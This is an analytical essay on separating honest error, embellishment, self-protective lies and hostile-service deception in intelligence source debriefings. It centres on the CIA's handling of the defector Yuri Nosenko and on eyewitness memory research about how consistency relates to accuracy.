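# Telling honest error and embellishment apart from deception in source debriefings

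## What a source debriefing is, and four ways a statement can be false

In a source debriefing, an intelligence service questions a person who gives it information, to learn what that person knows. The source may be a defector, who has left his country for good, or an agent in place, who still works inside the organisation he reports on. Debriefing differs from questioning meant to extract a confession. The same officer may do both with the same source, and may have to choose between them before he knows whether the source has anything to confess.

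Some of what sources say is false. They forget dates, exaggerate their own importance and leave out things they are ashamed of, and occasionally a hostile service has sent one to mislead. An officer who notices a false statement has to decide which of these explains it, often with little evidence besides the source's own word.

### Who asks the questions, and what they want

Stanley Farndon supervised interrogations for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). His 1960 article "The Interrogation of Defectors", published in the agency's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how the CIA handled defectors from Eastern Europe. Two officers with different jobs questioned each defector in turn.

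The counterintelligence interrogator, who deals with hostile services and their agents, goes first. He wants to know whether the defector is "genuine, an enemy agent, or just a swindler". On the first day, in a safehouse, the defector fills in a questionnaire about his life and escape, and in the evening he has an informal dinner with his interrogator. The service records the dinner conversation to compare it with what he says later. Formal sessions start the next day. The interrogator writes up each one, checks the story against every record and every other source he can reach, and is careful not to reveal what those other sources have told him. He turns any remaining discrepancies into questions for a polygraph examination, which records the defector's pulse, breathing and skin conductance while he answers. If most of the evidence favours the defector, the service clears him. The process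 took one to four weeks, and about two for most genuine defectors.

A second officer then takes over and asks for the information the intelligence service's customers want, without revealing to the source which items they are after. Farndon called this stage "positive intelligence debriefing", but debriefing in the broader sense includes the earlier sessions, which also seek information. The source now reports for work five days a week, draws a small salary, and depends on the service for lodging, papers and eventual resettlement. Farndon thought a man in this position, no longer under suspicion, would be truthful "with reasonable certitude".

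That seems optimistic. Dependence gives a source a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to make himself look more useful than he is. Farndon himself observed that defectors soon learn they receive favours in proportion to their cooperation. He also observed that leading questions draw the answers a source thinks his questioner wants, and so produce a good deal of fabrication. Even when an officer is satisfied that a source is not working for the enemy, the officer has not established that any particular statement is true.

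### Bona fides, and why nobody can check loyalty directly

The first interrogator tries to establish the source's bona fides. The CIA (1963), in its manual on counterintelligence interrogation, defined the term as evidence or reliable information about a person's identity, his personal history (including any intelligence work), and his intentions or good faith. In practice, the interrogator is checking whether the source is who he says he is and is acting without the direction of a hostile service. A swindler who invents a career to sell fails on identity or history even though no service directs him, while a plant, meaning a false defector or agent whom a hostile service has sent or controls, may be who he says he is.

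The plant's prepared life story is his legend. According to Farndon, a good legend follows the agent's real life quite faithfully and omits only his recruitment and his intelligence work. His school, his regiment and his wife's maiden name will therefore all check out, and the interrogator has to look for signs of the missing recruitment. Suppose a man describes contacts with foreigners but says Soviet security never questioned him about them. Soviet security usually questioned and warned people who had such contacts, so one explanation is that he already belonged to the security service. Farndon listed more than a dozen warning signs of this sort. He cautioned that no single one shows hostile control, although he thought several together "establish a strong prejudice". Many of them also fit an innocent life, such as relatives in the United States, black-market dealings or a period the man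 cannot account for.

A source's intentions are harder to check than his identity and history because they leave very few traces that other people can look up. The documents that would reveal them, an agent's file and his orders, are in the hostile service's own registry. The officer therefore has to rely on indirect signs, and the obvious ones are weak. A stated motive, for example, is poor evidence because both plants and genuine defectors usually claimed to be anti-communists. Many of the genuine defectors admitted under closer questioning that they had fled a prosecution or an unfaithful wife.

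Good information is better evidence, since a hostile service loses something with every real secret it gives away, but it is still not conclusive. *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal CIA reinvestigation of the agency's most disputed defector case, recounts how the example of Heinz Felfe shaped CIA officers' thinking. Felfe rose to be deputy chief of Soviet counterintelligence in the West German intelligence service while working for the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. Some CIA specialists believed that the KGB had built his career by letting him detect a considerable number of its own productive operations in Germany. The reinvestigators noted a debate about how much those operations were worth, but found enough substance in the theory to explain its strong effect on the officers who held it. If the theory is right, a source's true reports do not prove his loyalty, though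 they may be strong evidence of it.

### Two questions about a false statement

Once an officer has established that a source's statement is untrue, he can sort the possible explanations by asking whether the source believes it and whose purpose the falsehood serves.

| Kind of false statement | What it is | Does the speaker believe it? | Whose purpose does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A mistake, for instance of memory or understanding | Yes | Nobody's, as far as the speaker knows |
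| Embellishment | A knowing exaggeration, usually of rank, role or access | No | His own: he hopes to gain by it |
| Self-protective lie | A knowing falsehood that hides something embarrassing or keeps him safe | No | His own: he fears losing by the truth |
| Directed deception | A falsehood told on behalf of a hostile service, to mislead the listener about something that matters to that service | No | The hostile service's |

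A debriefer can learn little from the words of a statement alone. In an invented example, a defector tells his debriefer, "I was a major when I left the army," but a staff list that the debriefer has good reason to trust gives his rank that day as captain.

He may have made an honest error. He thinks he was a major because his colonel told him that his promotion had gone through, and he left before learning that the ministry had never signed the order.

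The source is embellishing if he knows he was a captain but claims a higher rank because he has noticed that the Americans give better rooms to senior men.

The sentence would be a self-protective lie if he really had been a major until a disciplinary board reduced him to captain for taking money from the mess fund, and he wanted to hide that from the people deciding whether to trust him.

He may instead be a plant, and the wrong rank part of a directed deception. In that case, his service has sent him with false missile-deployment documents that no captain would have seen, and has told him to claim the rank that would have given him access to them.

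In all four versions, the staff list proves that he was not a major, but the surrounding history differs. The debriefer can look for some of that history, such as a promotion that stalled in the ministry, a habit of inflating other things, or a disciplinary hearing. He can also ask what else depends on the rank. If the boaster has to give up his claim to be a major, he loses some face and perhaps a better room, but his account of daily life in the regiment still stands, whereas without the rank nobody has a reason to believe in the plant's documents.

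Embellishment and self-protective lies overlap, since a source may claim a higher rank partly out of vanity and partly to hide a demotion. Both serve the source's own purposes. When judging bona fides, it matters more whether a lie serves those purposes or a hostile service's than which of the two kinds it is.

A harder case is a genuine source whom a hostile service has fed false information without his knowledge. The service is being deceptive, but the source makes an honest error when he repeats the information. An officer can therefore be right to trust the source and still receive a false report.

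The four labels apply to statements, not to the people who make them. A plant may forget dates or boast for his own reasons, and a genuine defector may lie repeatedly. Farndon wrote that fear of reprisals against relatives at home was often reason enough for a genuine defector to give evasive and misleading answers. A source can be an unreliable witness even about his own career without being anyone's agent, so the claim that he is a plant needs its own evidence. Experienced officers have found it hard to keep the two questions separate. John Hart, a retired CIA officer who spoke for the agency before a committee of the House of Representatives, had come to discuss a defector's credibility and not his bona fides, but he admitted in the *Testimony of John Hart* (1978) that he had difficulty telling the two apart.

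### What a wrong judgement costs

If officers believe a plant, they take in false information and may misjudge other sources, because they also use what he says to assess them. Reagan (2014), in *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals*, a glossary for US defence personnel, quotes the intelligence historian Nigel West on a possible example. West saw some evidence that the KGB protected its most vital sources by planting false clues in Western mole hunts, the searches services make for traitors in their own ranks. The fear of such agents was well founded, because by the early 1960s Western services had discovered KGB agents in senior positions, including Felfe, as well as Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence.

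Rejecting a genuine source also does harm. The service loses what he knows, and the habit of suspicion spreads to other cases. The CIA concluded that its over-suspicious style of analysis in the 1960s had impeded the development of new sources and cast doubt on agents it already had. One of the agents doubted was Oleg Penkovskiy, an officer of Soviet military intelligence who spied for the West. According to the CIA's 1976 reinvestigation, James Angleton, the agency's counterintelligence chief, was telling people outside the agency that Penkovskiy was a Soviet provocation while Penkovskiy was supplying large amounts of information of great strategic value.

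A service that wrongly decides a defector is a plant can also do him great harm. He is in the hands of people he was brought up to regard as enemies, and Hart testified that some of the defectors he took into custody first asked him, "When are you going to kill me?" A defector has usually broken with his family and friends as well as his country, and he has nowhere else to go.

Believing a plant is an easier mistake to discover than dismissing a genuine source, because operations that rely on the plant may go wrong and expose him. Officers tend not to follow up a dismissed source's leads, so they don't get the results that might have shown he was genuine.

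### The Nosenko case in outline

On 5 June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, the KGB officer guarding a Soviet disarmament delegation in Geneva, approached an American diplomat, who put him in touch with the CIA. Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer sent to meet him, cabled Washington within the week that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides".

Nosenko went home to Moscow, returned to Geneva in January 1964 and defected. Hart told the committee that by then Bagley and his superiors had concluded, largely because of warnings from an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, that the KGB was sending Nosenko to mislead them. Nosenko also said that Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's accused assassin, had not been a Soviet agent, which made the question of Nosenko's honesty urgent.

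He admitted several lies, and the CIA confined him for 1,277 days, until October 1967 according to the AP news agency. The CIA's Office of Security then reexamined the case. *KGB agent defected, then was imprisoned three years by the U.S.* (Los Angeles Times, 2008) reports that the agency found him a legitimate defector in 1969. He later worked for the agency as a consultant. A month before he died in August 2008, CIA officials brought him a flag and a letter of thanks from the director.

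Bagley never accepted the verdict. Cornwell's obituary *Yuri Nosenko* (2008) noted that Bagley's 2007 memoir, *Spy Wars*, still argued that Nosenko was probably a plant. In 2012 Bagley told a conference that secrecy in both East and West still hid the period's moles and deceptions, and that it was "far too early to close the book" (proceedings in Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*).

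## Checking the record and the interviewer's own expectations

Before sorting a false statement into one of the four kinds, an officer needs to know that the source made it and that it was false. Nosenko's interrogators were often wrong about one or the other. Some of the lies they accused him of were mistakes in the CIA's transcripts, and some of the gaps they found in his knowledge were about things a man in his job may never have needed to know. He also told real lies, which the errors in the record made harder to identify.

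### How the CIA wrote down what Nosenko said

Nosenko preferred to speak Russian at the five meetings in Geneva in June 1962 because he could be more precise in it than in English. He spoke very fast, sometimes loudly and sometimes in an excited whisper, and Bagley, whose Russian was only fair, could not follow most of it. A second officer, a native Russian speaker, joined from the second meeting. According to the CIA's 1976 reinvestigation, this officer made matters worse because he showed off his own knowledge instead of listening, and gave inaccurate English summaries of Nosenko's answers instead of translating them.

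A tape recorder was running, so an accurate record was still possible, but the tapes of the first two meetings were very poor. The second meeting was the longest of the five, at nearly eight hours, and Nosenko arrived half-drunk and kept drinking.

Back in Washington, on 18 June, Bagley began dictating 30 memoranda from his own notes. The second officer read them, changed little, and then spent much of the summer producing what the CIA called transcripts. He dictated these straight into English, using Bagley's memoranda as a guide, instead of following the usual method of transcribing the tapes in the original languages and then translating. Hart went further in the *Testimony of John Hart*, telling the House committee that the records came from the notes and not from the tapes. On either account, Bagley's misunderstandings could pass from his notes into the memoranda and then the transcripts,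 so agreement between the two was weak evidence that either was right.

Few of the people who judged the case could have noticed. Angleton's Counterintelligence Staff had no Russian linguist to assign to the case, as the CIA's reinvestigators pointed out, and relied on translations. Record-keeping was no better just after Nosenko defected in 1964. Officers taped most of the first debriefings in the United States, but nobody transcribed the tapes, and the reports were based on notes.

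### What he had said on the tapes

In March 1964 the CIA brought in Petr Deryabin, a KGB officer who had defected ten years earlier, to examine Nosenko's reporting. Deryabin found the tapes hard to make out and switched to the transcripts, but soon realised that they did not match what he remembered hearing. After comparing the two point by point, he reported "a large number of errors", gave nine major examples, and offered to prepare a complete list on request. The CIA's reinvestigators found that nobody had prepared the list and perhaps nobody had asked for it.

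Hostile interrogation began on 6 April. Eleven days later the interrogators challenged Nosenko over a claim in the 1962 transcripts that he had personally recruited an American professor in Bulgaria. He denied having said so. He said he had happened to be in Sofia when the Bulgarian service was planning an operation against the man, and had advised it on how to approach him. Deryabin, who had been listening from the next room, went back to the tapes, wrote out the two passages in which Nosenko had mentioned the case, and found that they agreed with what Nosenko was now saying. Every later paper on Nosenko's bona fides still repeated the false claim and left out his denial. Early in 1965 Deryabin checked another disputed "claim" from 1962, and again Nosenko was right.

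If a transcript contains errors, a source who accurately repeats what he said two years ago will contradict it at those points. An interrogator who trusts the transcript will think the source is changing his story. This will happen more often with sources who have better memories.

The CIA was very slow to correct the transcripts. Later in 1965 it began a proper transcription of the 1962 tapes, with Russian speech transcribed in Russian and English speech in English. It did not have a full English translation until mid-1968, more than half a year after Nosenko's confinement had ended. A commentary completed around the start of 1969 took some 35 pages to cover only the major errors and their effects on the case. Its length suggests how bad the transcripts were, but not what share of the charges against Nosenko depended on them.

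### A school called Frunze

Hart gave the committee an example of a faulty transcript. Nosenko had mentioned attending the Frunze Naval Preparatory School, but according to the *Testimony of John Hart*, the transcript recorded him as a graduate of the Frunze Military Academy, which Hart compared to West Point.

The CIA reinvestigation that Hart had led two years earlier prints the passage, which differs from his version. It comes from a meeting on 25 January 1964, not from 1962. In it Nosenko says that he attended a navy preparatory school in Baku, that he "even studied in Frunze", and that he had not yet graduated from Frunze when the war ended. The word "academy" does not appear. The interrogators supplied that word because the only Frunze they knew was the naval academy, the Soviet counterpart of Annapolis. They did not know that a preparatory school, at roughly the level of an American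 high school, had the same name. Hart was speaking from notes about a case he knew very well, and his version looks like an honest error of the kind he was trying to explain.

The misunderstanding had serious results. In April 1964 Nosenko repeatedly told his interrogators that he had attended the preparatory school, not the academy, and they recorded this as an admission made "under pressure". He did not know he was admitting anything, because he had never realised they thought he claimed to have attended the academy. A memorandum of 14 April concluded that the gaps in his account of his early life raised some possibility that "we may not be dealing with the real Nosenko".

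Nosenko's schooldays also confused the interrogators, because the wartime naval schools kept their old names each time they moved, so that a boy could attend the Leningrad school in Baku. The interrogators took their confusion as a sign that something was wrong with Nosenko. Even the reinvestigators gave the moves of the Moscow school in one order in one chapter and in the reverse order in another. Nikolay Artamonov, a Soviet naval officer who had defected in 1959, identified Nosenko from photographs as a schoolmate from Leningrad. The interrogators used the differences between the two men's memories as evidence against Nosenko. They also began to suspect Artamonov, partly because his schooling was so similar, so a witness could not have helped Nosenko by either agreeing or disagreeing with him.

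The correction was also slightly wrong. In May 1965 Deryabin wrote out the disputed passage in Russian and then translated it, but he used "academy" for *uchilishche*, a word that also covers schools well below college level. His version also settles the matter less firmly than the reinvestigators thought, because in it Nosenko mentions a preparatory school and then a transfer to the Frunze *uchilishche*, which a listener could easily take for two schools.

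Checking the tape can also count against a source. Deryabin's translation confirms that Nosenko said he had fought near Novorossiysk as a student, so the claim was not a transcriber's error. *Conclusions and Comments in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (Solie, 1968), the Office of Security's report, reproduces an autobiography that Nosenko wrote in October 1967, in which he says only that he tried twice to volunteer for the front and failed.

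### What a deputy section chief should know

Once an officer is sure what the source said, he still has to examine what he is comparing it with. Nosenko had spent his career in the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, which handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union. He was the first KGB officer with that background to talk to the CIA, so his interrogators had very little to check him against. They based their idea of the directorate on defectors who had worked elsewhere, some of whom had left before 1954.

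The clearest example is Nosenko's claim that in 1960 and 1961 he was a deputy chief of the section that worked against the American embassy in Moscow. In October 1964 Bagley wrote a memorandum arguing that this was completely false, and included a job description under nine headings. According to Bagley, a deputy section chief knew all the section's operations well enough to stand in for his chief. He approved the monthly plans for safehouses and agent meetings, read every operational plan and set priorities for microphones and telephone taps. He or his chief was almost always present when the section recruited an important target. Nosenko did not know what a deputy chief would know, so Bagley concluded that he had not held the post.

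Bagley named four other defectors as authorities for this description, but the CIA's reinvestigators noted that none of them had ever been regularly employed in the Second Chief Directorate. Bagley also wrote that Nosenko himself had confirmed much of the description when speaking in general terms, which counts in Bagley's favour.

In January 1965, when asked about his own work, Nosenko described it differently. He said his main task had been to supervise operations against the embassy's code clerks, and that otherwise he did whatever his chief told him to do. He had sometimes performed the duties on Bagley's list, but they were not his fixed responsibilities. He said the other officers in the section were not children and did not need him to teach them their work. Investigators later verified his detailed account of the code-clerk operations, with few exceptions.

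Part of the trouble came from one Russian word. Nosenko had called himself a *zamestitel*, and his questioners took this to mean an American "deputy", the second in command, who takes over when the chief is away. The CIA looked into the term in 1968 and concluded that "assistant" was perhaps the most accurate translation. A Soviet office might have five or six such deputies, or more, and the title did not carry the same authority or the same automatic right to replace the chief. Nosenko had therefore claimed a smaller job than the one Bagley tested him on. Solie thought "Deputy to Chief" was probably the better term, but still used "Deputy Chief" throughout his report.

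The translation is only a partial defence. The CIA's researchers described multiple deputies as common "at least at the higher levels" of Soviet offices, but a section stood two levels below a directorate, so their finding may not apply to it. Nosenko's knowledge of the code-clerk work is stronger evidence, because investigators could check it and it matches the job he said he did.

### Gaps in the CIA's own knowledge

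The interrogators also assumed that if the agency had no record of something in Moscow, it had not happened. Nosenko said that he alone had been responsible for operations against John Abidian, the embassy's security officer. He said that a maid had treated Abidian's clothes with a powder that activated a sensor in the Soviet postal system, and that the KGB had picked up three letters Abidian posted for the CIA. The CIA had no record of a maid and held the story against Nosenko. The CIA's reinvestigators later established that a maid who worked for an American woman at the embassy had been looking after Abidian's flat informally. Abidian did not formally hire a maid until some months after his last letter. Nosenko also said that Abidian had visited a site in Moscow intended for secret messages in the Penkovskiy case. The reinvestigators had strong circumstantial evidence that Nosenko was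 right, but no confirmation.

In January 1969 two officers of the CIA's Soviet division looked back at the assumptions behind these judgements. One wrote that the division, lacking solid information, had measured Nosenko against a "stereotype" of the Second Chief Directorate, and that some of its assumptions were too finely drawn. The other thought the division had exaggerated what the directorate could do. The division's officers had assumed that the KGB watched Americans in Moscow so closely that Nosenko must have heard about whatever CIA officers there were doing. They even questioned why he didn't know about incidents that they only assumed the KGB had arranged.

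This second officer also thought his colleagues had misjudged the directorate's purpose. They had faulted Nosenko, particularly over Abidian, for not knowing things that would matter only to someone hoping to recruit an American official. Nosenko had said that the main aim, except with code clerks, was to keep such officials under control. If so, the FBI's work against Soviet officials in the United States was a better comparison than the CIA's attempts to recruit Soviets abroad.

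### The contradictions that remained

Removing a bad standard removes the evidence that depended on it, but does not show that Nosenko would have passed a good one. Some of the contradictions were also plainly his own. *Nosenko's KGB Career*, part of the CIA's long written case against him, lists what he said about the date he joined the KGB:

| When he was speaking | When he said he had joined |
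|---|---|
| 9 June 1962 | March 1953 |
| 31 January 1964 | About the beginning of 1952 |
| February 1964 | May 1952 |
| 6 April 1964 | 5 or 7 September 1952 |
| 8 April 1964 | Mid-March 1953 |
| 27 October 1966 | Mid-March 1953 |

On the last occasion Nosenko said he had known the 1952 dates were false when he gave them. Solie, who concluded in his favour, accepted that Nosenko had moved the dates deliberately to hide a failed examination. Better transcripts could not have removed this discrepancy. If anything, the bad transcripts obscured it, because this real falsehood was mixed in with dozens of false accusations.

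The two sides also disagreed about a biography that the CIA compiled from its transcripts in February 1964 and gave Nosenko to correct. He asked for only one noticeable change, the removal of a one-year counterintelligence course that he had not claimed. The CIA's reinvestigators thought that he was tense and impatient and had paid little attention to the rest. According to *Nosenko's KGB Career*, officers discussed the new dates with him, he repeated them, and he then studied and approved the text. His approval carries some weight on the dates, since he had introduced them himself, but much less on the mistakes that came from the transcripts. The interrogators should not have used the whole document as the baseline for detecting lies.

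The CIA concluded in 1976 that the doubts about Nosenko's bona fides were "of our own making". That goes a little too far, because he had given some grounds for doubt himself. But the officers in 1964 could not have known how much was left to explain, because they had not yet separated the contradictions he was responsible for from the ones they had created.

### A procedure for checking

Solie's re-examination, which began in October 1967, avoided many of these faults. He recorded the interviews and had them transcribed, took Nosenko through his whole life again, including what others had already covered, and sent copies to the FBI and the Counterintelligence Staff. The earlier interrogators had given the Office of Security only written summaries. The one weakness of his method was that he worked in English. Nosenko's English autobiography contains the phrase "deputy chief", so a reader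 with only that document would not have the Russian word, *zamestitel*, to look up.

The case suggests four safeguards, each with its own warning signs.

1. Record every session in the language the source speaks best, and write out that language before anyone translates it. Something has gone wrong if a conversation held mostly in Russian survives only in English, or if nobody can produce the source's own word for a disputed rank or school. A detailed denial ("I never said that, I said this") is a reason to play the tape before challenging him again.

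2. Give the recording to a second translator who has seen neither the first translation nor the case officer's notes. Errors will then appear as differences between the two versions. If both versions contain the same odd mistake, and it is also in the notes, the second translator was not independent. Where English has no close equivalent, the original word should stay in brackets beside the translation, so that a choice like Deryabin's "academy" is visible to the next reader.

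3. Keep a log of the questions, in the words the interviewer used. A fault here often appears as an "admission" or a "change of story" for which nobody can say what the question was. The log also shows what nobody asked. In 1962 Bagley and his colleague followed up little of what Nosenko told them, and in early 1964 officers held back questions for fear of revealing what they knew, so his silence on a subject may only reflect theirs. When interrogators later tested him on three schoolmates whom Artamonov had named, they gave him the names out of context. He recognised all three as schoolmates but placed them at other schools. A reader needs to know how they put the question before deciding what that answer is worth.

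4. For each thing the source "should" know, write down the reason before asking him about it. The note should say who supplied the expectation, and whether that person worked in the same unit in the same years. The expectation is suspect if it goes back to someone who never worked there, to the English translation of a job title, or to the absence of an entry in the service's own files. If several of the source's failures go back to one such assumption, they are not separate pieces of evidence. It is also worth putting the same questions to comparable sources whom the service already trusts. The CIA's reinvestigators wrote that hardly any Soviet source could measure up to what the agency expected of him, and a test that genuine officers fail as well cannot pick out a plant.

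## Sorting discrepancies by what memory research says about them

Some discrepancies remain after a careful check of the record. A tape may confirm, for example, that the source said one thing in March and another in May, and that the difference is not the translator's error. Such changes can mean quite different things, and asking whether he "changed his story" does not distinguish between them.

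Suppose a defector says in March that his colonel wore a moustache at a farewell dinner, and in May that the colonel was clean-shaven that night. This is a contradiction, because the two statements cannot both be true. If he names a guest in March but not in May, that is an omission. If he names a guest in May whom he did not mention in March, that is a reminiscence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says honest people do all three, and advises interviewers to work out which one they are looking at before judging the statement.

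Sorting discrepancies takes some judgement. A source who says his chief carried a pistol, and later calls it a Makarov, has added a detail without contradicting himself. If he first speaks of "about ten" men and later names twelve, an officer could call the change a contradiction, two reminiscences or no change. Researchers have the same trouble deciding what counts as one detail, which may be one reason their results differ.

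### Why an honest account changes

Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) reason in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* that if a person's answer changes between two interviews, something else must have changed too. They suggest it could be the memory, the way the person searches it, or how sure he has to be before he answers.

The memory changes because details fade, some faster than others. A defector who has told the story of his escape a dozen times remembers it well but slowly forgets the layout of his last office. New information also becomes part of the memory. If a debriefer shows him a photograph of the colonel between the two interviews, he may sincerely report the moustache in the photograph as one he saw at the dinner. An addition may make his account more accurate if it came from a good photograph, or less accurate if it came from a leading question,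 and often neither he nor the officer can say afterwards which was the source.

The search depends on cues, meaning the questions and surroundings that prompt it. When asked who came to the dinner, the source lists his friends. When asked to name the guests seat by seat, he remembers a doctor he hardly knew, and may miss a friend who had left early. A different question can therefore produce both a reminiscence and an omission, even though his memory of the dinner hasn't changed. *A case study of witness consistency and memory recovery* (2016) describes a more gradual effect, in which each attempt at recall brings back more of the original circumstances, and these bring back further details. So a person can remember new things about an event even while he is forgetting it.

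The third change is in the source's willingness to guess. A source told to report only what he is certain of will say he does not remember the date. If the next officer tells him any date would help, he will offer one, and perhaps a different one the week after. Nosenko's interrogators gave him strong reasons to guess. According to the CIA, they tried to throw him off balance by telling him they had proof he was lying and that he could only confess. They also treated gaps in his knowledge as evidence against him. The agency's reinvestigators accepted that he had been inconsistent and could not adequately answer some questions, but thought this pressure had helped to spoil the questioning.

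To choose between these explanations, an officer needs the log of questions, because interviewers rarely remember the exact wording of their own.

### How often each kind of statement is right

Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, tested how much an honest account changes in two days. They showed 168 psychology students a three-minute police training film of a simulated robbery. After an unrelated questionnaire, the students wrote down as much as they could remember. Some simply described the robbery, while others were told to recount it in chronological order, in reverse order, from the police officer's point of view or from the robber's. All the students wrote a second account 48 hours later, with either the same instructions or different ones.

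Gilbert and Fisher found that 98% of students added at least two details in their second account, and that changing the instructions increased the number. The average student repeated 20.4 details from the first account, dropped 9.2 and added 8.4. Leaving contradictions aside, nearly three in ten of the details in the second account were therefore new. These students had watched three minutes of film and had no reason to lie. A defector who spends weeks describing a whole career has many more opportunities to drop and add details.

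Because the experimenters had the film, they could also check who was right. Fisher and colleagues give these accuracy rates:

| What the witness did | Share of the statements that were correct |
|---|---|
| Gave the same answer both times | 0.95 |
| Gave the detail only the first time (omission) | 0.93 |
| Gave the detail only the second time (reminiscence) | 0.87 |
| Gave incompatible answers (contradiction) | 0.49, averaged over the two interviews |

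At most one of two incompatible answers can be right, so the average accuracy for contradictions cannot exceed 0.50. The students averaged 0.49, which means they had almost always given the correct answer once. An officer who finds a contradiction should therefore keep both versions and try to find out which is true. CREST recommends discussing it with the person, who may have a plausible reason for the change.

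These rates will not apply exactly to a source describing, in a foreign language, what happened ten years ago. The large gap between contradictions and everything else probably will remain, since much of it arises because two contradictory details cannot both be true. The accuracy of reminiscences is less settled, because some other experiments have found them clearly less accurate than repeated details. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a witness first reports a reminiscence later than a detail he goes on to omit, and has had longer to forget. When experimenters at the University of Illinois allowed for this in 2016, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between reminiscences and omitted details, though both were less accurate than repeated ones. There seems to be little reason to distrust a detail just because the source did not mention it the first time.

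### Whether a changeable witness is a poor one

A lawyer who catches a witness in one contradiction often asks the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony. How much doubt is reasonable?

A source might make 100 statements in his second interview, of which 80 repeat what he said earlier, 10 contradict it, and 10 are new. On Gilbert and Fisher's rates, about 76 of the repeated statements will be correct, along with 4.9 of the contradictory ones and 8.7 of the new ones, for a total of 89.6. If he had been consistent on the ten points where he contradicted himself, the total would be 94.2. The ten contradictions therefore reduce his correct statements by fewer than five in a hundred, even though they would look alarming in a memorandum.

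The calculation assumes that a person who contradicts himself is as reliable as anyone else on the other 90 points. Most of the eyewitness experiments support this assumption fairly well. Fisher and colleagues report that the correlation between a witness's inconsistency and his overall inaccuracy generally ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.35, differences in consistency account for only about 12% of the differences in accuracy.

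Brewer and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, found that potential jurors rated statements that conflicted with earlier ones as the strongest sign of inaccurate testimony. In a second study, the researchers showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in overall accuracy, though counting contradictions and measuring general agreement together did somewhat better than either alone. Accuracy about one part of the robbery, such as the robber's appearance, also did not predict accuracy about another, such as what the bystanders did. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people take in the parts of a complicated event more or less separately, so a mistake about one part is only weak evidence of mistakes about the others.

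The Illinois experimenters got a less comforting result. Students who dropped or added more items between two memory tests were less accurate about the items they gave both times. In the first experiment, 77 students looked at pictures of 60 objects, played a computer game for a few minutes, and typed the names of all the objects they could remember. They repeated the test after a few more minutes of play. The correlation was −0.76. In the second experiment, 150 students studied 40 real objects on a table, and the correlation was −0.46.

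A few students with extreme scores accounted for much of this. Without them, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.23, and when the experimenters marked spelling and synonyms more leniently, the second weakened to −0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggested that willingness to guess explained the correlations, since somebody who types whatever comes to mind will make more mistakes and give different answers each time.

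The smaller Illinois correlations fall within the range that Fisher and colleagues report, so the two sets of results are not opposites. The Illinois students were also only listing objects, so they could not contradict themselves in the usual sense. But the finding gives a debriefer a reason to look at the whole pattern. An ordinary number of changes is weak evidence against the rest of an account. A source who makes far more changes than other people who have answered the same questions may be a habitual guesser, and it is worth asking him how sure he is of each item. If he was unsure from the start about most of what he changed, the parts he was surer of may still be usable.

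### What people remember after decades

Laboratory studies test students who have little at stake and little time to forget. Real-life evidence covers longer periods, but usually nobody can check what happened.

Fisher and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Wagenaar and Groeneweg that compared what Holocaust survivors said in the mid-1940s about their imprisonment with what they said in the mid-1980s. Most of the recollections matched, especially those of central events and actions. The inconsistencies were typically in details such as dates and where things were. In another study, people described their everyday activities in 1960 and again in 1995. Their two accounts mostly agreed on whether they had played sports or visited friends, but agreed less on how often. People who remember a political assassination or a terrorist attack are similarly consistent about the event but sometimes inconsistent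 about where they heard of it, or from whom.

Severe stress does not seem to make accounts drift in any simple direction. A review of 37 studies of traumatic memories found that accounts in some studies became slightly more consistent over time, but not by enough to matter in practice. Even a consistent account may be inaccurate, since a survivor may place a beating in the same wrong camp every time.

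A debriefer should therefore expect a genuine defector to be fairly steady about what he did, and less steady about when, where and how often he did it. Nosenko gave shifting dates for joining the KGB, and later said he knew some of them were false when he gave them. Without that admission, the discrepancies would look harmless by this standard. An officer can learn from memory research that honest people make a certain kind of mistake, but not whether a particular defector made it honestly.

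### Remembering a fact but not where it came from

People can also remember something correctly but be wrong about where the memory came from. Psychologists call this a "source-monitoring error", where "source" means the origin of a memory, not the person an officer is debriefing. Someone may think he saw something that a colleague described to him, or remember a detail from one event as part of another.

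Intelligence officers have many chances to make this mistake because they see some operations themselves, read about others in files and hear about still others from colleagues. Nosenko appears to have confused two dead drops in Moscow, hiding places where an agent and his handlers can leave things for each other without meeting. An officer could easily do that if, for example, he had worked on one site and only heard about the other. Both would involve the same city, the same kind of surveillance and many of the same colleagues, so he might attach the date or the American visitor from one to the address of the other.

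An interrogator who knows only one of the sites will find such an account partly right and partly impossible, and may think the source is reciting a badly learned legend. The interrogator can test whether the source has instead mixed up two sites by asking how he knows each part of the story, whether he stood in the street himself, read a surveillance report, or heard about it from someone, and from whom. If the parts turn out to be true of two different places, the source has made a mistake about real knowledge. This does not clear him, because a hostile service could have supplied that knowledge, but the false statement is no longer a reason to think it did.

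Hart may have made the same kind of mistake when he attached the Frunze misunderstanding to the 1962 transcripts.

### Nosenko's drinking and his memory score

Hart told the committee that investigators had neglected simple human explanations for Nosenko's contradictions, including that he drank heavily and had a poor memory. Both explanations have some merit, but less than Hart thought.

According to Hart, Nosenko spent about an hour and a half before each meeting in Geneva making sure nobody was following him, by visiting four or five bars and having a Scotch and soda in each. The CIA officers then gave him more to drink. When Hart asked him about it a few days before the hearing, Nosenko said he had been "snookered" at all the meetings. He said he had sometimes exaggerated the importance of his activities, and sometimes had not really known what he was doing and was just talking. In early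 1964, after his defection, he went through a period of drinking from the morning more or less until he slept.

Drinking makes people talk more carelessly, so it could well explain a wild claim or a guess. It is a weaker explanation for false memories of events years earlier, because alcohol interferes mainly with forming new memories and much less with recalling old ones. It would more likely have damaged Nosenko's memory of the Geneva meetings, yet in both disputes that Deryabin settled from the tapes, Nosenko had correctly remembered what he said there. He was also sober enough in 1962 to give useful information about microphones hidden in the American embassy in Moscow, where searchers found 52.

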